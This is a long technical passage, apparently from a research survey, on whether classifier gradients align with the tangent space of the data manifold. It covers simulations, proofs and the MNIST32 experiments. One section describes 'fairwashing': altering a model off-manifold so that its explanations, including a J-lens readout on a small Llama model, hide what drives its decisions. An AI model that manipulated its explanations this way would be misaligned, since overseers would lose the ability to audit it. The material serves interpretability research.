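The normal weights keep their starting values, so smaller starting values give a smaller normal gradient. If the initial entries have standard deviation $\beta$, the normal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2a(d-k)/m}$ with high probability. The standard choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$. Reducing it to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings the normal gradient below $1/\sqrt d$. For 1,024 pixels, that makes $\beta$ about 45 times smaller and brings the normal gradient below 0.03. L2 regularisation, which is the same as weight decay for plain gradient descent, multiplies the bound by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps. With $\eta\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the same reduction takes about 38,000 steps.

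In 2023 Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor moved the decision boundary further away in directions normal to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on its distance within the subspace.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect comes from large initial weights and unfinished training, and vanishes at convergence. This is true in relative terms, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the tangent weights grow without limit and eventually become much larger than the normal weights, which do not shrink.

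The tangent fraction can approach 1 very slowly. Suppose a linear model starts with weights $(0, 1)$ and trains on a single image $(1, 0)$ labelled $+1$. Under the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss once scores are large, training with very small steps gives a first weight of $\ln(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of steps times the step size. The tangent fraction reaches 0.9 at $s \approx 7$, 0.99 at about 1,100 and 0.999 at about 5 billion. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights still matter in practice, since real training is finite.

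They also prove that a normal gradient can remain after training converges. In their data, each cluster of images lies near a flat piece of low dimension, and a random offset shifts each piece away from the others. When a two-layer ReLU network converges, its weight vectors point along weighted sums of training images, so their normal parts are weighted sums of the offsets plus some noise and no longer depend on the starting weights. The perturbation needed to flip a label becomes smaller as the number of normal directions grows. The offset identifies the cluster, and the cluster determines the label, so the network is using real information that lies outside the tangent space.

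The result on L2 regularisation leaves open whether the network still fits the data while its normal weights shrink. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no ReLU between them. The networks reconstruct signals that lie in an unknown subspace from a smaller number of measurements. The task is regression, but the product of the matrices is the network's derivative at every input, so a bound on its off-subspace part also bounds the normal part of every output's gradient.

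With all layers training at once, gradient descent with weight decay first quickly reduces the reconstruction error to a level set by $\lambda$. It then shrinks the off-subspace part towards zero over a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, while the error stays small. More decay speeds up this shrinkage but worsens the fit. Without decay, the trained network remains sensitive to noise. For 200-dimensional signals in a five-dimensional subspace, with 100 measurements and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the theory gives errors of about $11.5\sigma$ without decay and $2.2\sigma$ with it, up to constant factors. Laus and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ReLU network trained on a union of three subspaces, but they have no proof for that case.

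The claim about the weights alone holds for any network whose first layer is linear, whatever follows it, by a lemma in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026). With weight decay, the first-layer weights along directions absent from the training data decay as $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. Without it, they do not decay. The lemma does not determine the length of the input gradient, because that also depends on the later layers, which training changes.

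Convolutional networks differ because they apply one small filter across the whole image. Each update to the filter combines patches, which can span every direction in the filter's space even when the images span few directions in theirs. Melamed and colleagues leave these networks to future work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that small adversarial perturbations exist for convolutional networks with random weights and smooth activations, but it doesn't cover training or data confined to a subspace.

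Real images fit a subspace only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times lower. In linear regression, gradient descent corrects the weight along a principal component at a rate proportional to its variance, so it would correct the weights in these directions about 250 times more slowly on average. Their starting values would still gradually fade. Laus and colleagues say that their theorem is not informative for data of this kind.

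### Choosing the normal gradient at will

As the three-pixel wire showed, a classifier's outputs on a curved manifold can leave the normal part of its gradient undetermined. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in general in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Given any smooth function $f$ on the manifold and a smoothly varying normal vector at each point, there is a smooth function $F$ on all of pixel space that equals $f$ on the manifold and whose gradient there has the chosen vectors as its normal part.

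To prove this, pick coordinates near a point so that the manifold is the set where $z_{k+1}, \dots, z_d$ are all zero. Then define

$$F(z) = f(z_1, \dots, z_k) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{d} v_j(z_1, \dots, z_k)\, z_j.$$

The added sum is zero on the manifold, and its derivative with respect to $z_j$ there is $v_j$. This gives a separate $F$ near each point. We join these pieces with a weighted average whose smooth weights add to 1 everywhere. All the pieces have the same value on the manifold, so the terms from differentiating the weights cancel there, leaving the chosen vectors.

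On the wire, adding $1.5(x_2 - x_1^2)$ to the score left a gradient of $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The quantity $x_3 - x_1(1-x_1)$ is also zero on every image, and subtracting 0.5 times it removes the rest of the normal part, leaving a gradient of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ with a tangent fraction of 1. If the multipliers are functions of $x_1$, we can set the normal gradient independently at each image on the wire.

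Manipulation cannot change the tangent part of the gradient, because the scores on the manifold determine it. This gives little protection when the manifold's dimension $k$ is small. For digits on a ten-dimensional manifold in 1,024 pixels, about 99% of the squared length of a picture unrelated to the data is normal to the manifold, and a manipulated classifier's gradient can reproduce that part exactly.

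Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank whose loan model has a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. A third input, tax paid, is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is therefore zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times it to the score without changing a decision. The weights become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, which makes gender look irrelevant. Projecting either model's weights into the tangent space gives about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, where gender again has the largest weight.

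The theorem guarantees only that a suitable smooth function exists, so Anders and colleagues also tried the manipulation on trained networks. In 2020 they trained copies of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST classifiers to keep the original outputs while producing explanations shaped like the number 42. This also worked on test images, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Projecting the copies' explanations into an estimated tangent space made them resemble the original explanations again.

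*How to track your tangent space* extends the theorem to derivatives averaged over many points, as in the J-lens for language models. Changing the network off the manifold can shift the average by any matrix that gives zero on every direction that is tangent to the manifold at almost every point. On a flat subspace, the tangent part of the average therefore stays fixed. A circle has no such directions, so no part of the average is fixed, although the tangent part of the derivative at each point is. In a test on a small Llama model, an added adapter moved "banana" down to rank 83 in the readout for one sentence and put "toaster" first, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same.

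In the same experiments, removing the normal part of a trained network made the J-lens considerably worse at most tasks, so that part evidently carried information learned in training.

### A perfect classifier with a normal gradient on half the data

In Theorem 1, Bordt and colleagues use a constructed curve to show that good generalisation is not enough to align the gradients of an unmanipulated classifier with the manifold.

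In two dimensions the curve is a square with corners at $(-\tfrac12, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, 1)$ and $(-\tfrac12, 1)$, which are slightly rounded to make the curve smooth. An image's label is the sign of $x_1$. Bordt and colleagues remove the images with $|x_1| < \varepsilon$, which leaves a narrow gap between the classes.

With more pixels, the curve follows the edges of a hypercube. For three pixels it starts

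$$(-\tfrac12, 0, 0) \to (\tfrac12, 0, 0) \to (\tfrac12, 1, 0) \to (-\tfrac12, 1, 0) \to (-\tfrac12, 1, 1),$$

alternating between the first pixel and a new one. Further straight segments, which leave the edges, bring it back to the start. Their lengths are such that exactly half of the full curve runs along the $x_1$ axis, and the other half runs perpendicular to it.

The classifier is an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with the largest possible margin, meaning that its lowest score in favour of the correct class is as high as it can be for weights of a fixed size. The proof follows the method of an earlier theorem on feature leakage and shows that two kinds of neuron are enough. Up to a constant factor, the classifier is

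$$f(x) = \max(x_1 + \varepsilon,\ 0) - \max(\varepsilon - x_1,\ 0).$$

The classifier labels every image correctly, and its gradient at every image is a positive multiple of $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The tangent fraction is 1 where the curve runs along the $x_1$ axis and 0 elsewhere, except at the rounded corners. On the square with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 49.5% of the images have a tangent gradient and 50.5% have a normal one. The theorem guarantees more than 49% of each, which requires a narrow gap, since at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the tangent share would be only 44%.

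The theorem is that such a dataset exists, and the even split comes from the dataset's design. If the images lay along the $x_1$ axis, the same classifier would have a tangent fraction of 1 throughout. If they lay on two separate segments, at $x_1 = -\tfrac12$ and $x_1 = \tfrac12$, the fraction would be 0 throughout, and accuracy would still be perfect. That second dataset is a small version of the shifted clusters that Haldar and colleagues studied.

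On Bordt and colleagues' curve, the average fraction is about a half for any number of pixels. For 1,024 pixels the random baseline is 0.03, so this classifier's gradients are on average much better aligned than chance. The curve therefore shows that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee an aligned gradient at every image, but an example like the two segments is needed to show that accuracy need not produce any alignment at all.

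Bordt and colleagues conclude that training with stochastic gradient descent can by itself cause misalignment. They rely on earlier work that connects the training of infinitely wide networks to maximum-margin classifiers, and on a 2022 simulation of an ordinary two-layer network. The theorem itself describes the maximum-margin solution. A network that stops training after a finite number of steps may also have leftover weights in normal directions, which would make the split between 1 and 0 less clean.

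The curve raises a problem for the manifold hypothesis about explanations. The first pixel alone determines the label, and the gradient points along that pixel's axis, $x_1$, at every image. Where the curve runs perpendicular to this axis, moving along the curve changes neither the label nor the score. A tangent explanation there would have to be zero or highlight pixels that the classifier ignores. The normal gradient is a correct explanation, but its tangent fraction of 0 would count against it. These "images" are abstract lists of numbers, so the example cannot test whether people would find a normal gradient readable. The example fits the rival proposal of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients should follow the part of the image that carries the label.

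Bordt and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for alignment. Suppose each class score equals the logarithm of that class's density, up to a constant, and the density at any point is the density at the nearest manifold point times a factor that falls with distance from the manifold. A small step normal to the manifold from an image on it leaves the nearest point unchanged, and the distance factor peaks on the manifold, so the score's normal derivative at the image is zero.

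This helps to explain when training on noisy images should improve alignment. If all the images lie in one flat subspace and the noise around each is the same, the normal part of the noise carries no information about the class, so the best classifier ignores it and the normal gradient disappears. But for the two segments, if they are long and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best classifier's log-odds away from the ends are $x_1/\sigma^2$, because noisy images from one segment can land near the other. The gradient of the log-odds is still entirely normal, since the direction that separates the classes is not tangent to either segment.

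## Simulations on spheres, planes and other simple shapes

On a sphere centred at the origin, the normal direction at a point $x$ is $x$ itself, and every direction perpendicular to $x$ is tangent. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used this shape to test whether adversarial examples exist on the data manifold. Their two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, so a classifier only has to tell the two radii apart.

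### Errors on concentric spheres

They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. To search for errors, they started from a correctly classified point, took gradient steps that raised the loss, and rescaled the point to its original length after each step. The rescaling undoes the normal part of a small step, so only the tangent part of the gradient has an effect. This search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

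Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, note that Gilmer and colleagues' result on the sphere casts doubt on the idea that adversarial examples leave the manifold. In their own experiments, though, unrestricted attacks did leave it. The two findings are compatible because Gilmer and colleagues never let their search leave the sphere.

Any classifier that mislabels even a small share of the sphere must have errors near typical points, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. By Gilmer and colleagues' approximate bound, if a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Each sphere has 499 tangent directions and only one normal direction, so the nearby errors are not caused by having many normal directions. The same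 count gives a random baseline of 0.999 for the tangent fraction.

The study measured error rates and distances, but not gradient directions. Its second network, whose hidden units square their inputs, is simple enough to work the direction out. After a rotation of the axes, its score for the outer sphere is proportional to

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i x_i^2 - 1.$$

The network classifies both spheres perfectly if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. At a typical point, the effects of the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out.

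The gradient at $x$ is the vector with entries $2\alpha_i x_i$. If the coefficients have mean $\bar\alpha$ and standard deviation $s$, its tangent fraction at a typical point is about

$$t \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha^2 + s^2}}.$$

When the coefficients are equal, the gradient is exactly normal. If they follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, about 60% of them are outside the permitted range and the tangent fraction $t$ is 0.45, but the estimated error rate is still below one in a trillion. In a more extreme case, Gilmer and colleagues estimate that a classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make only about one error in $10^{14}$. Its tangent fraction would be $\sqrt{0.62} \approx 0.79$. On these spheres, a higher tangent fraction indicates a worse classifier.

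### Separate manifolds and a shared manifold

To see what the ideal gradient is, add Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to the points on both spheres. Rotating space changes neither class's density, so each density depends only on the length $r = \lVert x\rVert$. The ideal classifier's log-odds are therefore some function $h(r)$, and their gradient is

$$\nabla h(\lVert x\rVert) = h'(r)\,\frac{x}{r}.$$

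This gradient is radial, so it is normal to both spheres and its tangent fraction is 0. It is also steep, because for small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-odds in favour of the outer sphere rise at a rate of about $0.3/\sigma^2$. The normal gradient is also the right explanation, because moving a point on the inner sphere outward by 0.3 makes it a real member of the other class, whereas moving it along the inner sphere never changes its class.

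Now put both classes on the same sphere, with one class more common in the north and the other in the south. Suppose the noise is the same for both, and the class densities $a$ and $b$ split as in Bordt and colleagues' condition for alignment, into a value at the nearest point of the sphere, $\pi(x)$, and a distance factor $q(x)$. The factor cancels in the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{a(\pi(x))\,q(x)}{b(\pi(x))\,q(x)} = \log\frac{a(\pi(x))}{b(\pi(x))}.$$

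The gradient therefore has no normal component, so its tangent fraction is 1 wherever it is nonzero. For example, if the class densities on a unit circle are proportional to $e^{x_1}$ and $e^{-x_1}$, the log-odds are $2x_1/\lVert x\rVert$. At the point $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient is $(1.28, -0.96)$, which is perpendicular to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

The same holds for other manifolds. In *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026), a function that depends on $x$ only through the nearest manifold point has its gradient in the tangent space at that point, even when $x$ itself is off the manifold. With Gaussian noise, the densities factor in this way exactly if the manifold is flat and approximately if it is curved. Equal noise matters here. If one class were noisier, the distance from the manifold would itself be a clue to the class, and the ideal gradient at noisy points would have a normal part. (For the concentric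 spheres, the gradient stays radial even if one sphere is noisier.)

Trained networks can be far from the ideal. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses an earlier finding about networks trained on concentric spheres. If each training point moves along its radius to the other sphere, which reverses its correct label, the network misclassifies all the moved points. Its score does not change sign along the radius, the only direction in which the correct label changes.

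Datasets whose classes lie on separate manifolds are a limited test of the manifold hypothesis about explanations. On such data, a low tangent fraction may mean that the classifier found the direction that separates the classes, or that its gradient has large, irrelevant components normal to the manifold. These datasets can supply counterexamples to the claim that better explanations are closer to the tangent space, but they cannot show whether a training method improves explanations by moving gradients towards that space. When the classes share a manifold and have equal noise, the ideal tangent fraction is 1, and any shortfall comes from the classifier or its training.

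Whether classes share a manifold can depend on what the researcher calls the manifold. If the classes are two concentric circles in a plane, the ideal gradient is normal to the circles but tangent to the plane. A single generator for all ten digits puts them on a common surface, whereas ten generators, one per digit, may not. Like the hypercube curve, a shared manifold of abstract points tests only the geometric half of the hypothesis.

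### A decision boundary that clings to the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) placed both classes on the same manifold. The points in their three-dimensional dataset lie on a horizontal plane halfway up a unit cube, in clusters that alternate between the two classes like the squares of a chessboard. One might expect the trained decision boundary to consist of vertical walls between the clusters, where the gradient would be horizontal and so tangent to the plane. Shamir et al. also trained on a two-dimensional version, with both classes on one line.

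The network had 4,000 hidden ReLU units and fixed random output weights of 1 or −1, and was trained for 200 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. Within the first few epochs, the decision boundary moved close to the whole plane, a phase the study calls clinging. It then slowly formed dimples, shallow bends that pass below the clusters of one class and above those of the other. Arrows drawn at the training points show almost vertical gradients, but the study gives no angles or tangent fractions.

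Shamir and colleagues attribute this to how training bends the boundary. Each update pushes the boundary roughly perpendicular to itself, and a score that is steep in the vertical direction lets very shallow dimples separate the clusters. The network's starting weights may provide much of that steepness. With PyTorch's default initialisation and half the hidden units active, the vertical derivative of the untrained score is typically about $\sqrt{2000/9} \approx 15$. A training point with a score of 1 would then be about 0.07 from the boundary. If early training brings the scores on the plane close to zero before it separates the clusters, and the vertical derivative stays large, the boundary must stay close to the plane. Training can also change the vertical weights, because this plane does not pass through the origin.

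Gradients in such simulations are not always normal to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues mention a linear synthetic case in which the adversarial perturbations lay entirely within the manifold.

They argue that adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. Deeper dimples have steeper sides, so the gradient should gain a larger tangent part. This would explain the readable gradients of robust models without assuming that these models rely on different features of the image. A plot of two networks with the same starting weights shows deeper dimples after adversarial training, but they again report no gradient measurements.

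Adversarial training helped less in a similar experiment in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022). Both classes lie on a horizontal plane in three dimensions, separated by a sine curve. Neither a standard network nor an adversarially trained one had a nearly vertical decision boundary, and the adversarially trained network's boundary did not fully follow the sine curve within the plane. Only a third network, made robust to perturbations in the normal direction, had a nearly vertical boundary. The plots do not show general adversarial training turning gradients towards the tangent space, although this dataset could have revealed that effect.

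Criticism of the dimpled manifold model has mostly been indirect. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists it among several competing explanations and calls the existence of adversarial examples an open problem. Shamir and colleagues leave open why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. There is also some evidence against their claim that networks are mainly vulnerable off the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. These rates depend on how far each attack is allowed to move an image, so they are not a direct comparison of the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts.

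Newer measurements on photographs only partly fit the model. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training made the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks flatter and moved them further from the images. The greater distance fits deeper dimples, but the flatness is harder to reconcile with the model, in which adversarial training makes the boundary turn more sharply. Doubling a dimple's depth without changing its width doubles the curvature at its bottom, so deeper dimples could be flatter only if they also became much wider.

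### Adding normal directions

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) varied the codimension $d-k$, the number of normal directions, while keeping the data densely sampled. Its CIRCLES dataset has two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. Adding coordinates that are always zero increases the codimension without changing the circles. As the codimension increased, standard networks with 100 hidden units became steadily less robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled almost all the same adversarial examples.

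Based on the proofs for subspaces, one reason may be that the circles lie in a plane through the origin, so each added coordinate gives an attacker more leftover weights to use. How much the total effect grows depends on how the starting weights scale with $d$.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a different reason why adversarial training may not solve the problem. It trains the classifier to label a ball around each training point correctly, but these balls fill little of the space around the manifold when the codimension is high. Their PLANES dataset has two parallel two-dimensional planes at a distance of 2, with 450 training points on a grid spaced so that every point of the planes is within distance 1 of a training point. For this grid, their bound implies that the balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most $\pi/d$ of the region within distance 1 of the planes, where $d$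 is the dimension of the whole space. This limit is 26% in 12 dimensions and 0.6% in 502.

Networks trained against perturbations of length 1 still failed under shorter ones, and the length needed to make them fail fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

For standard networks on CIRCLES, they also measured the angle between the normal space and one-step adversarial perturbations, which point along the loss gradient. An angle below 10° corresponds to a tangent fraction below 0.17. The shares given below for random vectors follow from the geometry and are not from their study.

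| Normal directions | Perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random vectors within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell take the measured angles as evidence that adversarial perturbations are well aligned with the normal space. The alignment is much stronger than chance with 1 or 10 normal directions, but only slightly stronger with 100. With 500, the gradients are within 10° of the normal space less often than random vectors are.

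Even the clear results do not show a defect in the networks, because the classes lie on separate circles and the ideal gradient points in the radial direction, which is normal to each circle. In two dimensions, this is the only normal direction, so the 88% means that most gradients were close to radial. In higher dimensions, separating the radial part of the gradient from the part that leaves the plane of the circles would be more informative, since only the second part is useless for classification.

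Adversarial training does not always make gradients tangent at the data. On a two-dimensional version of PLANES, with the classes on two parallel lines, their adversarially trained networks had tiny gradients at the data points, but these pointed straight towards the decision boundary, normal to the lines. A tangent gradient there would have been wrong. Just off the lines, the gradients curved into tangent directions.

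### Which studies measured gradients

Several other simulations measured only errors. *Distance Learner* (2022) embedded spheres and interlocking spirals in up to 500 dimensions, and found adversarial examples for networks that made no errors on concentric spheres. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used a known generating process and 66 million training samples. Attacks became over 90% less effective when they were restricted to the manifold or when small perturbations were added to the training data. This is evidence that most of the original attacks relied on leaving the manifold, but it does not show which way the gradient points at a data point.

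*Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) measured how closely gradients align with the direction that correctly changes a point's class, using concentric spheres and pictures of large and small squares. On concentric spheres, that direction is radial, so better alignment means that a smaller fraction of the gradient is tangent to the sphere.

| Study | Where the classes lie | What it measured |
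|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Separate spheres | Errors and distances to them |
| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell | Separate circles or planes | Errors; angles of loss gradients on the circles |
| Shamir and colleagues | One line or plane | Decision boundaries; gradient arrows without numbers |
| *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* | One plane | Decision boundaries |
| *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* | Separate spheres; two sizes of square | Gradient alignment with the class-changing direction |

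None of these studies reports tangent fractions for classes that share a manifold, the design best suited to the question.

Two recent simulations use suitable manifolds but study generative models instead of classifiers. *Align Your Tangent* (2025) uses a two-dimensional surface of images to split changes in a generator's output into tangent and normal parts. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) tests a denoising network on 32×32 images of a blurred spot that moves around a circle. These images form a curve in 1,024 dimensions, and a formula gives its tangent at every point. Labelling each image by which half of the circle the spot is on would create a classification task with both classes on one curve, and researchers could view the classifier's gradients as images.

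## Digits sampled from an autoencoder

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues built MNIST32, a dataset whose classes share one surface and whose gradients people can judge by eye. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits that look handwritten. A decoder generated each 32×32-pixel image from a ten-number code, so $k = 10$, $d = 1024$ and the random baseline is 0.099.

All ten digits lie on the same surface, so with equal noise the ideal tangent fraction is 1, as it was for two classes on one sphere.

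### The recipe

The recipe starts with a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. Bordt and colleagues used a variant, the β-TCVAE, which minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \alpha\, I(x;z) + \beta\, \mathrm{TC}(z) + \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\Vert\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is how much information the code $z$ carries about the image $x$. The total correlation $\mathrm{TC}(z)$ measures how far the ten code numbers are from being statistically independent, and the final sum measures how far each one's distribution is from a standard normal. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 6$, the loss penalizes dependence between code numbers six times as heavily as an ordinary variational autoencoder does. This suits the recipe, which later draws the ten numbers independently. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were nearly equal for every real digit, most independent draws would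 give the decoder a combination that never occurred in training.

The new images also need labels. Bordt and colleagues passed the MNIST digits through the autoencoder and trained a second network to recover the original labels from the reconstructed images. (In their formal algorithm this network also receives the code, but their appendix mentions only the image.) The second network gave the original label for 96% of the test digits.

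Each new image then takes five steps:

1. Draw ten independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Decode them into an image.
3. Run the labelling network, which assigns some probability $p$ to its most likely digit.
4. Keep the image with probability $p^2$, and otherwise discard it and start again.
5. Store the most likely digit as the label, and compute the tangent space from the decoder's derivatives.

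The fourth step deals with images that fall between digits. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) shows the problem using an autoencoder with a two-number code. The codes of many 4s and 9s overlap, and an image decoded from the overlap may look like both. Filtering by $p^2$ keeps 98% of the images with $p = 0.99$ but 25% of those with $p = 0.5$. If a tenth of the raw images had $p = 0.5$ and the rest had $p = 0.99$, about 3% of the images kept would be ambiguous.

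The tested classifier was a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. After 50 epochs it was more than 99% accurate on the test images. Bordt and colleagues also trained the same architecture adversarially. At each training step they randomly chose a maximum perturbation length of 1, 4 or 8, then used 100 gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation within that limit.

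Perturbations of length 8 make this very strong adversarial training. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST digit is only about 10 away from a blank image, so a perturbation that long can fade the digit to about a fifth of its brightness or turn it most of the way into another digit. Milder training might give a different tangent fraction.

### Tangent fractions on MNIST32

The mean tangent fraction was 0.31 for the standard classifier's gradients and 0.68 for the adversarially trained classifier's. Input × Gradient, an explanation that multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value, reached 0.40 on the standard classifier.

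To compare these fractions with chance, we can work out how much squared length an average tangent dimension holds relative to an average normal one:

$$\frac{t^2/k}{(1-t^2)/(d-k)} = \frac{t^2}{1-t^2}\cdot\frac{1014}{10}.$$

| Vector | Mean tangent fraction | Tangent share of squared length | Squared length per tangent dimension, relative to a normal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 1 |
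| Gradient, standard classifier | 0.31 | 10% | 11 |
| Input × Gradient, standard classifier | 0.40 | 16% | 19 |
| Gradient, adversarially trained classifier | 0.68 | 46% | 87 |

The last two columns are calculated from the mean fraction, so in the three trained-classifier rows they are lower bounds on the averages over images. The fractions also vary widely between images, as the plot of individual fractions for the standard classifier has an axis from 0 to 0.8.

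Both classifiers' gradients clearly lean toward tangent directions, but neither comes near the ideal. At a fraction of 0.31, the normal part of the gradient is about 3.1 times as long as the tangent part. One reason may be that every MNIST32 image lies exactly on the surface, so the standard classifier's training data never penalises a large normal part. Real scans contain small irregularities that act a little like noise in normal directions, and training on them should make a network somewhat less sensitive to those directions. MNIST32 may therefore exaggerate how far standard gradients point away from the data.

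Bordt and colleagues also drew the tangent and normal parts of each explanation separately. The tangent parts were structured and often highlighted plausible regions. For a 3, for example, the places where extra ink would complete an 8 counted against the class. The normal parts were scattered positive and negative spots.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. A decoder with ten code numbers has to change many pixels together, so any vector in its tangent space, even a random one, will have visible structure. The 3 is stronger evidence because the highlighted region matters for telling one digit from another.

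### Why Input × Gradient scores higher

Besides Input × Gradient, Bordt and colleagues tested two other gradient-based explanations. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight line from a reference image, often black, to the image, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient had the highest fraction.

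The 2022 paper is inconsistent about SmoothGrad. One passage states that SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient on every dataset, but another states that it does not on MNIST32. The 2023 workshop version repeats the first claim.

The advantage of Input × Gradient may have little to do with the classifier. MNIST digits are white on black, so multiplying by the image removes the gradient from the background. The background hardly changes from one digit to the next, so most of what this removes is normal to the surface. If the multiplication removed only normal components, removing 40% of the gradient's squared length would be enough to raise the fraction from 0.31 to 0.40.

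A fairer baseline would multiply a random vector by the image as well. If $P$ is the projector onto the tangent space and $r$ is a random vector with independent entries of equal variance, the expected squared length of the tangent part of $x \odot r$ (the pixel-by-pixel product), divided by the expected squared length of the whole product, is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2\, P_{ii}}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The diagonal entries $P_{ii}$ add up to $k$. If every pixel had the same brightness, the ratio would be the usual $k/d$. But when the bright pixels are also the ones that vary along the surface, the ratio is larger than $k/d$.

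Suppose a digit's strokes fill a quarter of the image with pure white, and all ten tangent directions change only those pixels. The baseline for Input × Gradient is then $\sqrt{10/256} \approx 0.20$, twice the usual value. Input × Gradient's fraction of 0.40 would be only twice its baseline, while the plain gradient's 0.31 is three times its own. These figures are invented, and real tangent directions also change pixels just outside the strokes, but the example shows that a higher fraction need not mean Input × Gradient is more informative about the classifier.

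Adversarial training doesn't have this problem. The vector is a plain gradient in both cases, so the baseline is the same, and the increase from 0.31 to 0.68 comes from a change in the classifier.

### During training

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues measured the tangent fraction throughout training. It was no better than chance before training, rose quickly during the early steps, then declined as the classifier fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. The value of 0.31 is therefore specific to a training schedule, and stopping earlier could have given a higher one.

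Bordt and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones, so the images carried no information about the labels. They switched off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and trained for 3,000 epochs so that the network could memorise the labels. The gradients still reflected some of the manifold's structure. They conclude that the network learns part of this structure from the images alone.

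The proofs for subspaces suggest how this can happen. Gradient descent updates a fully connected first layer with combinations of training images, so training adds digit-like patterns to the initially random weights even when the labels are meaningless. The classifier here begins with convolutional layers and is trained with Adam, so the argument applies only loosely.

The same reasoning may explain the decline, although Bordt and colleagues did not test this. Because the surface is curved, the digits together span many more than ten dimensions, but only ten are tangent to the surface at any one digit. The classifier may first learn broad differences between digits, which many images share. As it then fits the remaining difficult images, it may also learn finer patterns that are combinations of digits but are mostly normal to the surface at a typical digit.

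This would also explain why higher accuracy does not necessarily improve alignment. The constructed curve proved that a perfect classifier can have gradients normal to the manifold, and here an ordinary classifier's gradients turned away from the manifold while its fit was still improving.

### Ten replications and a larger image

Results from a single decoder might depend on the particular surface it defines. Bordt and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds, training a new autoencoder, labelling network and classifier each time. In nine replications, the explanation methods ranked in the same order as before. In the other, no method seemed to improve on the plain gradient.

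The advantage of Input × Gradient is therefore fairly stable, but it can disappear when the decoder and classifier change. The replications compared explanations of standard classifiers. They did not repeat the comparison with adversarial training, which had by far the largest effect.

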